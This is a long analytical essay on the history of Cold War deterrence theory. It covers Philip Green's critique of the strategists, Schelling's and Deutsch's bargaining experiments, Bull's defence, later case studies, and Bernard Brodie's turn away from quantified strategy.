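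The strength of Green's objection also depends on the policy. A government that only wants to prevent an attack on its own cities needs its rivals to understand that such an attack would bring terrible retaliation, and quarrelsome, badly informed leaders can probably manage that. The objection is far more serious for a policy like Kahn's threat to answer an invasion of Western Europe with a first strike. That threat would require Soviet leaders to read a much less obvious signal correctly, believe it, and not panic and attack first.

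According to Green, Glenn Snyder, the political scientist who wrote *Deterrence and Defense* (1961), answered doubts about leaders' rationality by arguing that responsibility makes leaders careful, so even a reckless politician would behave sensibly as president. Green found this patronising. He thought it reflected the outlook of postwar liberals, who imagined that someone like Senator Barry Goldwater, a hard-line conservative, would "have" to adopt their version of rationality on taking office.

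Others at the time had noticed the caution that Snyder described. In December, a writer published by the U.S. Naval Institute (1964) observed that the superpowers seemed more inhibited about using force on a large scale because each could now devastate the other. The Cuban missile crisis, which both governments ended by compromise, fits that account. But Green had a good counterexample in Eisenhower, who had held the responsibility that was supposed to make men careful and had recently said that he had favoured using atomic bombs in Korea if China did not agree to a truce. However, China had no atomic weapons in 1953 and the Soviet Union had few. The Korean example therefore suggests that fear of retaliation restrained leaders more than high office did, which is closer to what the strategists had said.

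### Dividing a hundred dollars

Schelling had tried to show by experiment that opponents could reach an understanding without negotiating. When a game is not zero-sum, several outcomes are usually acceptable to both players, and the formal theory gives them no way to choose among these. Schelling thought people often settle on the same one anyway. He asked the two people in each pair to decide separately how to divide $100 between them. If their divisions matched, they got those shares, and if not, they got nothing. Most pairs chose an even split.

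Luce described a simpler experiment in his 1961 review of *The Strategy of Conflict*. Schelling asked pairs of people to name heads or tails, with a prize if they agreed, and 36 of 42 people chose heads. Two members of that group would match about three times in four, compared with half the time if they chose at random. Heads has no advantage over tails except that people expect each other to choose it. Schelling called such an outcome a focal point, and he thought wars had them too. Two enemies might tacitly agree to use no nuclear weapons more easily than to use no more than ten, because "none" stands out from every other limit, as an even split stands out from 53 to 47.

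Green admired Schelling's bargaining experiments as a criticism of formal game theory, but he denied that they had much to do with the Cold War. His first objection was that the players shared a culture. Their minds had met "in every essential", he wrote, long before they entered the laboratory, so the experiments could not show whether players split evenly because of the nature of bargaining or because of their common upbringing.

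Suppose that in one country nine people in ten split the money evenly and the tenth gives 60 per cent to the older player, while in another country nine in ten favour the older player and the tenth splits evenly. Two people from the same country match with a probability of 0.9² + 0.1², or 0.82. Two people from different countries match with a probability of 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.18. An experimenter who tested each country separately would find that people were very good at tacit agreement, and would be quite wrong about how often people from different countries match.

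Green's second objection was that the stakes were tiny or imaginary. The players had no emotional or ideological interest in the result, their threats were not real, and they had no history with each other. He added that many of the games, including the division of the $100, contained no real conflict, since a player who insisted on a larger share got nothing.

Luce had made a related point more gently. He thought the value of Schelling's examples often depended on whether one can treat governments and individuals as the same sort of thing. Schelling had also supplied no theory to organise the experiments, and Luce worried that others would now produce a "sprawling empirical literature of isolated and special findings". Some of the discussion of international conflict, including parts of Schelling's, struck him as "a form of rationalistic paranoia", and he said similar logic would seem to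 prove that a society of mostly unarmed people could never form. He did not blame Schelling, because nobody had better tools, but he told readers to look hard for hidden assumptions.

The best evidence on focal points comes from outside the laboratory. No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, although nuclear powers have fought long, frustrating wars against enemies with whom they shared very little culture. Schelling would have predicted roughly this, and it is evidence against Green's view that only similar people find the same line obvious. But fear of retaliation and public revulsion would have produced the same record, so it doesn't show that the focal point caused the restraint. Eisenhower's readiness to use the bomb in Korea also suggests that, in the early years, the line against using nuclear weapons was much less obvious to a president than an even split was to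 Schelling's volunteers.

### Two trucks and a one-lane road

Green asked why anyone should believe Schelling's experiments over those of Morton Deutsch, a psychologist who had reached nearly opposite conclusions. Deutsch and Robert Krauss published their bargaining studies in 1960 and 1962. In the game, as PsyBlog's *Negotiation In Psychology* describes it, two players each run a trucking company, Acme or Bolt, and try to deliver goods as quickly as possible. Each can take a short route or one so long that it loses money. Part of the short route is wide enough for only one truck, so if both players take it at the same time, one has to back up. Each player receives 60 cents per trip, minus a penny for every second it takes, so the sensible course is to take turns on the short route.

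The experimenters then gave some players a gate that could block the other truck from the short road. A textbook from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong lists three versions of the game: no gates, a gate for Acme only, and gates for both players. Over 20 trips, pairs without gates made about $2 between them. Pairs lost about $4 when only Acme had a gate and nearly $9 when both players did. A player whose opponent had a gate did worse by having one too. Bolt lost about $2.90 on average when only Acme had a gate, and about $4.70 when both did. In the later studies, Deutsch and Krauss let the players talk to each other, which helped surprisingly little.

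According to Green, Deutsch induced something like real hostility in his volunteers and concluded that the chances of long-run understanding in the Cold War might be dim. But Green's own objections also apply to Deutsch's experiment, whose players shared a culture and bargained over imaginary money. When the psychologist Philip Gallo ran a similar game for real money in 1966, his players cooperated much more. The contrast supports Green's narrower claim that the results depend on how the experimenter sets up the game, but it gives no reason to prefer Deutsch's pessimism to Schelling's optimism.

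Gates differ from nuclear weapons in a way that weakens the two-gate result as evidence against mutual deterrence. Closing a gate cost a few cents, so players did it often, and then did it again in revenge. Deterrence theorists relied on weapons so destructive that nobody would want to use them even once. The trucking game is a better model of a trade dispute or a series of minor provocations, where a side loses little by carrying out a threat and the other can retaliate the next day.

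### Values and the claim to expertise

Green argued that calling a strategy of deterrence rational implies that one knows what Americans value. Rapoport had denied that anyone could measure such values, but Green complained that the strategists had decided what they were before they began to calculate. He thought that the formal essays by Ellsberg and the political scientist Morton Kaplan proved only that deterrence is rational if the values connected with it are the nation's only values. An American who would rather lose West Berlin than kill millions of Russians would get a different answer from the same calculation.

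In *Deadly Logic*, Green argued that deterrence theory had a "hidden ethical stance". The theory, he wrote, "justifies the indiscriminate killing of innocent persons under certain circumstances", and phrases such as "the delicate balance of terror" kept readers from noticing this. He thought the strategists' basic mistake was believing they could separate the analytical parts of a policy problem from the moral and political parts.

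Green also thought that the mathematics made opinions look like findings. Morgenstern had declared that it was in America's interest for Russia to have an invulnerable retaliatory force, and that this could be rigorously proved. Green thought it pretentious to use game theory to make a point that people could reach without it. According to Peoples, Green concluded in the book that a reference to game theory could provide only "an algebraical illustration of a verbal argument that one has already made". This is a fair description of Morgenstern's argument but too strong as a general claim, since Schelling's model of surprise attack had given a result that few people would have guessed.

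Wohlstetter had criticized the scientists of the Pugwash movement, who came from both sides of the Cold War to discuss nuclear dangers, for speaking as authorities. To his knowledge, none of them had done an empirical study of the military operations likely in a nuclear war. Green replied that computers did not make a study like Kahn's any more empirical than the opinions of the philosopher Bertrand Russell. Secret information aside, he saw little in the strategic debate that was beyond a competent intellectual. He thought people could understand the choice between a small retaliatory force and one built to strike first, once somebody had explained it. A later essay in The New York Review of Books made much the same argument, saying that the idea of nuclear deterrence "did not need nuclear experts" to think of it.

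Green was right about the choice of aims but wrong about much of the rest. Wohlstetter's team needed detailed figures to compare bomber bases, and no competent intellectual could have reached its results from general knowledge. But the same people then spoke about the Soviet Union's intentions, where they had no comparable figures, and the public could not easily tell when they had moved from one subject to the other.

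Green thought this threatened democracy as well as scholarship. Experts have more prestige and better salaries than amateurs, so people interested in a subject want to become experts in it. If the profession accepts only those who already support deterrence, people who favour disarmament will look like amateurs however well they argue. The political scientist David Truman had written that a group's political influence depends on its access to decision-makers. Green borrowed this idea and argued that false expertise narrows that access.

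Green cited J. David Singer, who had used the strategists' own vocabulary to expose contradictions in their theory. When Singer used the same reasoning to design a disarmament plan, Green thought the result was a better case against disarmament than for it, and took this as evidence that the tools were biased. But another explanation is at least as likely. If an advocate of disarmament uses a method honestly and ends up with arguments against his own position, the method does not simply reproduce its user's politics.

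*Should Strategic Studies Survive?* (Betts 1997) in effect replies to Green's worry that experts displace the public in a democracy. Richard Betts, a political scientist at Columbia University, argued that if universities stopped teaching military subjects, no qualified civilians would be left to give independent advice on policy and budgets, and uninformed politicians or the armed forces alone would decide on war and peace. Both dangers are real, but Betts's argument works only if the experts are independent. That was harder to claim for analysts whose main client was the Air Force, although the base study shows that they sometimes told the client it was wrong.

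### Hedley Bull's defence

The fullest reply to these critics came from Hedley Bull, an Australian scholar of international relations who later held a chair at Oxford. According to the Harvard political scientist Stanley Hoffmann, who lectured on Bull's work after his death in 1985, Bull was close to realism and rejected all forms of utopianism. But in 1966 he had also attacked the "scientific approach" to international relations. *English School Diaries* (2021), a blog, reports that his targets included von Neumann and Morgenstern's game theory and Schelling's theory of bargaining. He said the approach's advocates were convinced that they were taking over a false discipline that had somehow escaped the scientific method, and he compared them to Robert McNamara arriving at the Pentagon as defence secretary.

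*Strategic Studies and Its Critics* (Bull, 1968) examined attacks on the strategists' methods, usefulness and integrity. Bull thought some of the attacks were too scurrilous to answer, but that others raised "issues of real importance".

On the charge of moral blindness, Bull replied that strategists were neither more nor less sensitive than other educated Westerners. They were trying to protect the national interest and to prevent nuclear war, which is itself a moral aim. As Peoples quotes him, what critics took for insensitivity was usually a "greater sense of the moral stature of the American and Western political objectives". Bull defends the strategists well as people, but in doing so he concedes much of Green's case. If strategists and their critics mainly disagree about how much Western aims are worth, then the strategists' conclusions rest on a political judgment that someone may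 reasonably reject. Green objected that they presented such conclusions as expert findings.

Critics also said that strategists took military force for granted and never seriously considered abolishing it. Bull agreed that they took its existence for granted but defended them, because force did exist and somebody had to learn to control it. He added that proposing disarmament is itself strategic reasoning, since it involves a claim about how weapons affect what states can achieve. For example, someone who believes a disarmed world would be safer must have some view of what a country could gain by hiding a few bombs. Bull had the better argument here. Green had complained that strategists disdained disarmament, yet his own notes list a 1961 study by Schelling called *The Stability of Total Disarmament*.

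The historian Michael Howard made Bull's argument more bluntly in 1976. He wrote that a political scientist may need the soldier and the policeman to create the conditions in which he can discover how to do without them.

Bull conceded that strategic studies had become too abstract and technical, and regretted that strategists paid so little attention to history and actual cases. He had been almost as sceptical as Green of the assumption that decision-makers are rational, and had joked in his 1961 book *The Control of the Arms Race* that the "strategic man" of such theories turned out, on closer acquaintance, to be an unusually subtle university professor. Colin Gray, a later strategist who saw little merit in most of the criticism from the left, agreed that game theory and systems analysis had set back thinking about nuclear strategy.

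By the end of the 1960s, even the strategists' defenders accepted much of Green's criticism of their methods, but they rejected his conclusion that the strategists' expertise was spurious and harmed both scholarship and democracy.

### What the case studies found

Betts observed that theories of nuclear deterrence had multiplied in these years while empirical studies of war lagged behind. The most important attempt to catch up was *Deterrence in American Foreign Policy* (1974), in which Alexander George and Richard Smoke examined eleven episodes, from the Berlin blockade of 1948 to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. They asked how each government had seen its options and why American attempts at deterrence had so often partly or wholly failed.

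They found that before acting, the challengers had usually calculated the risks and satisfied themselves that they could control them. A government that saw no American commitment, as in Korea in June 1950, might try to win quickly and present the result as an accomplished fact. If it was unsure about the commitment, it could make a limited probe and withdraw if the Americans reacted. If it believed the commitment was firm, it could still apply pressure in ways the Americans would find hard to answer, as the Soviets did when they closed the land routes to Berlin.

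A short calculation shows why a rational challenger might behave this way. Let him gain *G* if nobody opposes him and lose *L* if somebody does, and let *q* be the chance of opposition. His expected gain from acting is (1 − *q*)*G* − *qL*, which is negative only if *q* is greater than *G*/(*G* + *L*). With invented values, a threat has to be this credible to stop him:

| Challenger's option | Gain if unopposed | Loss if opposed | Chance of opposition needed to deter |
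|---|---|---|---|
| Full invasion | 10 | 90 | 0.1 |
| Quick seizure of a small area | 5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Probe, withdrawing if opposed | 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

A one-in-ten chance of a nuclear reply is enough to stop the invasion but does almost nothing to prevent the probe. Deterrence can therefore fail repeatedly even when everyone is rational. In his first argument, Green expected the trouble to come from leaders who could not calculate, but in these cases it came more often from leaders who calculated well, with aims and options that American planners had not considered. Green was still right to doubt that a leader sees a situation the same way as the analyst studying him.

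The case studies have an obvious weakness, which is that historians can find crises that happened much more easily than crises that didn't. If foreign governments considered 100 challenges in those years and American threats discouraged 89 of them, historians would find eleven crises. They would also find eleven if governments had considered only eleven challenges and the threats had discouraged none. George and Smoke could therefore explain how deterrence fails much better than how often it fails. None of their cases involved a nuclear attack on the United States, so the cases also show little about whether the central threat worked.

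*Deterrence Theory Revisited* (Jervis, 1979), a review of this research, called deterrence theory the most important American theory of international relations. But Robert Jervis, a political scientist who had written a book on how leaders misperceive each other, argued that the theory did not make clear where it stopped applying, gave no advice on how to change an adversary's motives, and ignored rewards. He also thought that earlier theorists, with a few exceptions such as Snyder, had exaggerated the importance of commitment, meaning a government's promise to fight, and had neglected how much each side cared about the thing in dispute.

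The neglect had practical consequences. Jervis argued that leaders who believe every dispute tests their reputation will overvalue winning disputes over places that matter little in themselves. He thought this explained a large part of American policy in Vietnam. He also suggested that America's final withdrawal may have impressed other governments less than its willingness to sacrifice so much for an unimportant interest. Green had warned that bad theory would lead to bad policy, though he was thinking of nuclear war and civil defence. On Jervis's account, the damage came in a conventional war in which Washington worried about its credibility.

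Jervis did not find the assumption of rationality useless. He noted Schelling's observation that it can be rational to be irrational, or to pretend to be, as in the game of chicken. But a theory that allows rational leaders to act irrationally on purpose is hard to test, because almost any behaviour will fit it.

Other scholars took up the question of culture, which Green had raised in criticising Schelling's experiments. In 1979 Ken Booth accused strategists of ethnocentrism, meaning that they interpreted other societies through the habits of their own. As Peoples summarises the argument, the American theorists assumed their own standard of rationality was universal and regarded any strategic thinking that departed from it as inferior. This created a serious danger that American planners would misread Soviet intentions.

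More recent work casts doubt on whether even the theorists' own government shared their assumptions. Texas National Security Review's *Book Review Roundtable* discusses *The Revolution That Failed*, a study of American policy between 1969 and 1979 by Brendan Green, a later scholar with the same surname. Many theorists believed that by then the superpowers had reached mutual assured destruction, a stalemate in which each could destroy the other whoever struck first. Brendan Green found that American policymakers were not convinced of this, did not think nuclear weapons had transformed international relations, and were far from sure that deterrence was robust. This is a problem for the strategists, whose theory did not describe how their own leaders thought. It is also a problem for Philip Green, who had argued that deterrence could work only if leaders knew and wanted what the theory required,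 because the peace held through a decade in which many of them apparently did not.

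## Bernard Brodie's turn against quantified strategy

Bernard Brodie came to share some of the doubts of Philip Green, who attacked the strategists from a university, while working among them at RAND. Brodie had called for a science of strategy before most of them had written on the subject, but by the 1970s he blamed the people who had developed one for much that had gone wrong in American policy. Because he published at every stage, the change can be dated, and it was less of a reversal than it looks.

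Brodie had already written two books on naval strategy when the United States dropped the atomic bomb. In his 1978 essay *The Development of Nuclear Strategy*, he recalled publishing the first analytical paper on the bomb's military implications in the autumn of 1945, when few other civilians took an interest in strategy. *Bernard Brodie and the Bomb* (Zellen, 2015) quotes the best-known sentences from the expanded 1946 version, in which Brodie wrote that armed forces had so far existed mainly to win wars and that from now on their chief purpose "must be to avert them". After Brodie died, Schelling (1979) ranked him first among the founders of the profession, both in time and in distinction, in *A Tribute to Bernard Brodie and (Incidentally) to RAND*.

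### A science modelled on economics

In his 1949 article "Strategy as a Science" (reprinted in Mahnken and Maiolo's 2008 reader *Strategic Studies*), Brodie attacked the way officers learned strategy. They memorised a short list of "principles of war" that had hardly changed since Napoleon's time. One principle on a then-recent Canadian list called for "balanced" use of forces and "judicious" spending of resources. Brodie didn't dispute it, but it didn't help a planner decide what was balanced or judicious. He was just as critical of slogans, writing of the military maxim, "No sooner does it become currency than it is counterfeit." For almost half a century, navies had designed warships around the claim that the ram was a ship's most formidable weapon, although battle had never borne it out.

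Brodie argued that battle experience, which officers trusted more than theory, would not be enough. Nobody had experienced the mass use of atomic bombs. A victory also doesn't prove that the winner decided well, because the enemy may have made worse mistakes. To learn from a war, an analyst has to work out what would have happened if the commanders had chosen differently.

Brodie wanted strategists to borrow from economics, the study of how to get the most from limited resources. His main example was marginal utility, the value of one more unit of something. Before Pearl Harbor, the US Navy had asked how many anti-aircraft guns would "cover" each quarter of a battleship and installed only that many. It should have asked whether another gun would be more useful than whatever else took up the same deck space. At Leyte Gulf in 1944, Admiral Halsey, who had learned never to divide the fleet,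 took ninety ships to chase sixteen weaker Japanese ones and left his other tasks undone. Most of those ninety would have been far more useful elsewhere.

Brodie used the same idea to define a "balanced force", a phrase the services used constantly when they argued over money. A force is balanced when the last unit of each kind adds about the same value. Suppose, as an invented example, that a government can afford 20 units, and that a bomber wing and an army division each count as one. Bombers help only in a general war and divisions only in a local one. In its own kind of war, the first unit of each is worth 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3, and so on. If the next war will be general with probability *p*, the last of *b* bomber wings is worth *p*/*b* and the last of *d* divisions is worth (1 − *p*)/*d*. These are equal, and the force is balanced, when *b* = 20*p*.

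| Chance that the next war is general | Bomber wings | Divisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 16 | 4 |

The calculation turns a vague quarrel about balance into a definite question about which war to expect. Economics can't settle that question, or the question of how much more a general war matters. If the government cares four times as much about winning a general war as a local one, the right force in the first row becomes ten of each.

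In 1949 Brodie already wanted analysts to estimate how probable different wars were and to tie every comparison to a specific enemy. He also admitted that marginal utility analysis would not have put more guns on the battleships if the Navy had kept undervaluing each gun. But he was far more hopeful about the comparisons themselves. That year the Defense Secretary had cancelled a very large aircraft carrier. The Air Force said carriers were vulnerable, and the Navy replied that it had lost no large carrier in the last three years of the war. Brodie thought neither claim helped much in deciding what the carrier could do that long-range bombers could not, and whether that was worth its price. He wrote that a study of that question would cost less than one B-36 bomber.

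### Doubts before the break

Seven years later, Brodie set much narrower limits on the method. In *Scientific Progress and Political Science*, a talk to an audience of mostly natural scientists, Brodie (1956) said that some of the most important policy questions were not directly researchable. Often the best an expert could do was find a few historical analogies, which became more doubtful as the situation became more novel. He called the attempts he had seen to put political science into mathematical symbols "forced, perverse, and usually ludicrous". He made an exception for statistical studies, and thought a systematic comparison of possible outcomes could count as operations research in a broad sense.

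This was four years before any of his colleagues went to Washington, so his scepticism about mathematics in politics can't have begun as a reaction to their success.

Brodie still agreed with them about the bombers. In the same talk he said that the United States could probably avoid an all-out war if it took precautions such as making the Strategic Air Command safer from attack. His 1959 book, *Strategy in the Missile Age*, drew together many ideas that his RAND colleagues had worked out. *Brodie's Brain* (2018), a post by Michael Krepon on Arms Control Wonk, shows that he thought a deterrent force had above all to survive an attack and, like Schelling, that Americans should want Soviet forces to be secure as well.

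But Brodie also felt that there was something "almost unreal" about a system that must always be ready to fire and must never do so. Krepon complains, with some justification, that Brodie could state conflicting conclusions without telling readers how to reconcile them. In one place Brodie wrote that a country must care how a nuclear war would turn out, since some results would be much worse than others. In another he wrote that it was unreasonable to accept enormous destruction merely to inflict more on the enemy.

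### Defending the group in 1964, leaving it in 1965

In 1964 Brodie still spoke for the scientific strategists in public. In "The American Scientific Strategists" he wrote sympathetically about their methods, though he valued game theory mainly as a reminder that an opponent will react to one's moves and saw little value in its mathematics. In September he defended the strategists in "Morals and Strategy", an article for the magazine *worldview*, which then printed an exchange of letters (Ritner and Brodie, *Morals and Strategy*). Peter Ritner, whom Brodie had accused of distaste for mathematical planning, protested that he had meant something else. He wrote that history was full of gifted advisers whom rulers had failed to understand, and wondered how often anyone in power could use Brodie's advice. Brodie replied that he had charged Ritner only with distaste for the work of a group of men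 at RAND, "of whom I happen to be one".

Six months later he complained that some of those men had been understood only too well. William Kaufmann, a political scientist who had worked at RAND, had published an admiring book about Robert McNamara, the Defense Secretary. According to War on the Rocks, Kaufmann had once been Brodie's student. Brodie's *A Review of William W. Kaufmann's The McNamara Strategy* (1965) traced McNamara's ideas to a small circle led by Wohlstetter, two of whose members, Henry Rowen and Alain Enthoven, had joined McNamara's staff. Brodie thought it was a mistake to call these RAND's ideas, because the circle kept rather apart from most of its staff.

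Brodie objected to the circle's policy of building up conventional (non-nuclear) forces and pressing the European allies to do the same, not to its calculations. He wrote that weighing cost against effect must be nearly as old as war, and that McNamara and some of his subordinates perhaps trusted the modern version too much, but he called this a criticism of "something marginal, not basic". He suggested that McNamara's passion for systems analysis had drawn him to these men, who "just happened" to hold a strategic philosophy that had nothing to do with this method.

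Kaufmann had written that nuclear threats had repeatedly failed to stop Soviet provocations and that more conventional forces would give the United States more options. Brodie asked which provocations Kaufmann meant. The most specific one he could find in the book was the Berlin Wall, which went up in August 1961. He asked what the United States would have done about the Wall with ten or twenty more divisions in Europe. The boldest Soviet challenge, placing missiles in Cuba, came after the Kennedy administration had substantially built up its conventional forces. McNamara himself had told Congress that Khrushchev withdrew the missiles because he faced the full military power of the United States, including its nuclear weapons.

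Brodie also looked for the number of divisions that would be enough. Kaufmann had said it was hard to take seriously any critic who would not name the proper level of forces, and Brodie replied that the advocates of the build-up had been just as vague. In January 1963 McNamara implied to one congressional committee that NATO should be able to contain almost any non-nuclear Soviet attack. Within a month he told another that conventional forces were meant only to deter small-scale aggression, which would require a much smaller army.

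This was a good criticism, but a systems analyst could have made it, since Enthoven's job was to ask how much was enough for what purpose. On this point Brodie was judging McNamara's circle by its own method, and he offered no figure of his own in the review.

Brodie also objected to how the United States treated its allies. Western Europeans had not felt much threatened for years and thought nuclear deterrence had worked very well. The French had built their own bomb, and Brodie thought Washington was entitled to oppose this but not to show outrage at their "doing simply what we have done". This came close to what he later said about a lack of political sense. An analyst's count of the divisions France might contribute won't matter if the way Washington asks for them offends the French government.

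He also suspected that the circle's ideas had won too easily. So few people wrote about strategy, and they knew each other so well, that a doctrine could seem to have overwhelming support once a small number of them accepted it. He included himself when he criticized the profession. Most people who work on policy try to influence their government, he wrote, and "as likely as not envy those who succeed".

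### Intentions and capabilities

Brodie made the other half of the argument three months later in a RAND memorandum, *Escalation and the Nuclear Option*, which he turned into a book the next year. He asked how likely a small war between the superpowers was to grow into a general one. Brodie (1965) wrote that "no special tools, devices, or gimmicks" would greatly improve such predictions, and that there seemed to be no substitute for "old-fashioned analysis".

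Brodie took a particular interest in the kind of war games that RAND's social scientists had run in the 1950s. He thought these games widened the players' view of a problem, but they could not reproduce the fear and responsibility that real leaders would feel, so a player's boldness or timidity mostly reflected what he already believed about leaders. Players also kept to whatever the group considered sensible, to avoid looking foolish in front of their colleagues. Brodie warned that consensus was "always our greatest enemy" when one was trying to clear away old errors.

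Brodie worried about the consensus around the "firebreak" theory, whose supporters held that the only practical way to stop a war from escalating was to keep a strict line between conventional and nuclear weapons. Schelling's argument about focal points supports this view. Brodie answered that a firebreak works only if the enemy believes in it too. He thought using nuclear weapons on the battlefield, or threatening to, was at least as likely to stop a war from growing as to enlarge it, provided leaders first judged what the enemy was trying to do.

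Brodie examined how Soviet leaders had behaved in past crises. During the Berlin blockade of 1948–49, they imposed their restrictions gradually over about three months and, as far as he could find, never clearly threatened force. When the Western powers flew supplies in, the Russians could have jammed the radar that guided aircraft down in bad weather, but did not try. In 1958 and again in 1961, they set a deadline for signing a separate treaty with East Germany and let it pass. In 1962, they removed their missiles from Cuba as soon as Kennedy showed he was ready to use force. Brodie concluded that the Soviet government liked to probe but was extremely cautious militarily, and that a massive conventional attack on nuclear-armed forces in Europe would be fantastically out of character.

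This is what Brodie meant by political sense, and it improves on asking only what Soviet forces could do. But the record he used came from a period of American superiority, which he himself thought helped explain Soviet caution. It was therefore weaker evidence about what Moscow would do once it had caught up.

His conclusion also didn't obviously follow from his evidence. The book's reviewer in The New York Review of Books noted in April 1967 that Brodie saw no good reason for the Russians to want to conquer Western Europe, yet urged a greater readiness to use nuclear weapons there. His strategy seemed to become more urgent as the Soviet threat declined. Brodie could have answered that he was offering a cheaper way to keep the Russians deterred than adding divisions. That answer would hold only if his judgment about escalation was right, and no one could test that without a war.

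### Gray's attack and Brodie's reply

In the autumn of 1971 Colin Gray, then a young British strategist, published "What RAND Hath Wrought" in *Foreign Policy*. He charged the civilian strategists with exaggerating how useful their theories were to governments and with applying ideas that had worked in some settings to others where they did not fit. Brodie replied in the next issue with "Why Were We So (Strategically) Wrong?" He largely accepted that the strategists had failed, with Vietnam as the chief evidence, and tried to explain why.

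Brodie's explanation was that many of the most influential strategists had trained as economists, knew little diplomatic or military history, and had poor political sense. He developed the charge in *War and Politics* (1973), which Zellen reports was his favourite of his own books. He argued that training in economics tends to make people impatient with political considerations that get in the way of their theories, and that economists rarely notice how much their ignorance of history handicaps them, because their subject is so much more developed than the other social sciences. Clausewitz and Jomini, the great military theorists of the Napoleonic period, had based almost everything they wrote on history.

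Brodie's view had changed greatly since 1949, when he recommended economics to officers because its theory was well developed. It had also changed since 1965, when he thought that the circle's policy and its method had come together by accident. He now held that the analysts' training had helped to cause their mistakes. He still accepted cost-effectiveness studies as a way to choose between weapons once someone had settled what the weapons were for. Such studies could compare two bombers that would do the same job, but they could not show whether the job was worth doing, or whether an ally or an enemy would respond as the plan required.

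The economists' training is a weaker explanation than it sounds. In 1965 Brodie wrote that everyone in the circle except Kaufmann had trained as an economist, but Wohlstetter, its leader, was a mathematical logician. Kaufmann, a political scientist who specialised in international relations, held the views Brodie objected to as firmly as any of them. Kahn was a physicist. Schelling was an economist, but he wrote more perceptively about threats and promises than most political scientists. Historians also gave bad advice about Vietnam, including Walt Rostow, an economic historian and one of the war's firmest supporters in the White House.

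Brodie's criticism of the questions analysts chose to ask was stronger. Someone with a method for comparing costs will look for problems that call for it, and may come to think of the rest as less serious. This criticism didn't depend on a theory about economists, and Brodie had seen military officers make the same kind of mistake with their maxims.

Brodie also took up morality in his later writing. Anthony Burke, who calls him an estranged member of the "nuclear priesthood", quotes a passage from *War and Politics* in which Brodie says that the morality of acts of war is an unpopular subject among soldiers, their civilian associates and writers on strategy, who dismiss it as irrelevant or fall back on "some convenient sophistry". Brodie had defended his colleagues in a 1964 article with "Morals" in its title, but nine years later he was making a complaint about them that Rapoport could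 have made.

### Vulnerable forces and dangerous governments

Brodie's last major charge was that strategists had mistaken a technical weakness for a political danger. Wohlstetter had inferred a "delicate balance of terror" from the vulnerability of bombers, and in the 1970s Brodie denied that the balance had been delicate. In the 1978 essay he complained that people in the defence community introduced scenario after scenario with the words "It is conceivable that". Those words were always true, since somebody had conceived of the scenario, and they gave no reason to spend money preparing for it.

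A simple model shows when each man would be right. Let a Soviet leader gain 1 if a surprise attack disarms the United States, and lose 50 if enough American weapons survive to retaliate. If the attack has a chance *s* of disarming the Americans, its expected value is *s* − 50(1 − *s*). Peace is worth 0, so he attacks only if *s* is above 50/51, or about 0.98. A study showing that *s* was 0.9 would be alarming, but he still would not attack.

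If the same leader is in a crisis and sees an even chance that the Americans are about to attack him, which would also cost him 50, waiting has an expected loss of 25. Attacking is then better once *s* is above 25/51, or about 0.49. Brodie's view fits the calm years, but Wohlstetter's fits a crisis like this one, in which a government could prevent a war by protecting its forces enough to lower *s* from 0.9 to 0.3.

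Brodie had given the technical work a good deal of credit. In the 1965 memorandum he called the chances of a surprise attack very small, and the "basic physical reason" he gave was that both sides had hardened, hidden or made mobile their retaliatory forces, as Wohlstetter and his colleagues had urged. He added a psychological reason, that each side had come to think the other less reckless. Other people's worries in the 1950s may be part of the reason his calm in the 1970s was justified.

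Brodie continued to believe that nuclear deterrence made a great war between the superpowers much less likely, that retaliatory forces had to survive attack, and that civilians belonged in the study of strategy. In *War and Politics* he suggested that the lingering fear that deterrence might fail helped make it work, since it kept leaders from tempting fate. But he no longer believed that skill at comparing forces made someone a good judge of governments.

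### Wohlstetter's side and the question of rivalry

Wohlstetter didn't accept that his kind of analysis left politics out. In his 1968 paper on method, he described it as the study of choices "of ends and of means" that other governments were likely to oppose. On this view, what the opponent wants is part of the problem, and an analyst who ignores it has done the work badly. The best parts of the base study fit this description, since his team questioned the aim of merely preserving bombers. But the team had no evidence about Soviet aims comparable to what Brodie drew from the Berlin crises.

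Michael Howard, who worked with Brodie on an English edition of Clausewitz, placed Brodie and Wohlstetter at opposite poles when he compared them after the Cold War. In Howard's account, Brodie looked to the past for principles, analogies and a kind of wisdom that nobody can put into numbers, while Wohlstetter wanted to solve immediate problems. Howard thought Brodie ended in despair about strategy because he could not see how nuclear war could ever serve a political purpose. Wohlstetter would have agreed about nuclear war, but he thought the weapons could serve a purpose without one.

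The comparison is helpful, but it best fits Brodie's views in the 1970s. In the mid-1960s he too thought nuclear weapons could be useful in peacetime, and the *New York Review* quoted him as saying that "appropriate manipulations of force and threats of force" could bring about deterrence in any showdown with the Soviet Union. Anyone who believes that needs to know which threats an enemy would find credible and which forces would survive to carry them out, and these are partly the kind of question Wohlstetter asked.

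Some people have suggested that rivalry and disappointment coloured Brodie's account. This is plausible, because he had been writing about nuclear strategy since 1945, and in 1961 younger colleagues gained influence with the Defense Secretary while he stayed in Santa Monica. Zellen describes Kahn as a later rival and notes that Brodie was probably less influential in his lifetime than several of his peers. Brodie admitted to envy, in general terms, in the same passage of the 1965 review where he assessed the circle's success. He introduced Rowen and Enthoven as "relatively youthful" members of the "whiz kids".

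Personal feeling is most likely to have affected what Brodie said about people, and his claim that nearly all of the strategists were economists was wrong about his chief rival. It matters much less to his argument about Soviet caution, which readers can check against the history of Berlin. It also doesn't explain the timing very well, because he had published his case against the conventional build-up by May 1963, over a year before he defended the scientific strategists in print. For a while he held both positions without apparent strain.

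### Can anyone check a judgment?

Brodie wanted strategists to rely more on history and political judgment, which raises the question of how anyone would know whether a judgment was good. He had acknowledged this difficulty in 1956. An expert on politics may reasonably think his intuitions sounder than a layman's, he said, but he can't prove it, so other people must accept or reject his opinion "on the basis of some one else's intuitions about his abilities". Brodie took some comfort from disagreement, because when trained experts argue, they reveal the knowledge they think relevant and the logic by which they apply it.

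In 1963 Thomas White, a former Air Force Chief of Staff, complained that the "often over-confident, sometimes arrogant young professors" lacked the worldliness to stand up to the enemy the country faced (quoted in War on the Rocks). White was appealing to his experience much as Brodie would soon appeal to history, but Brodie gave his evidence, so a reader who doubts that the Russians were cautious in 1948 can look up what they did with the radar.

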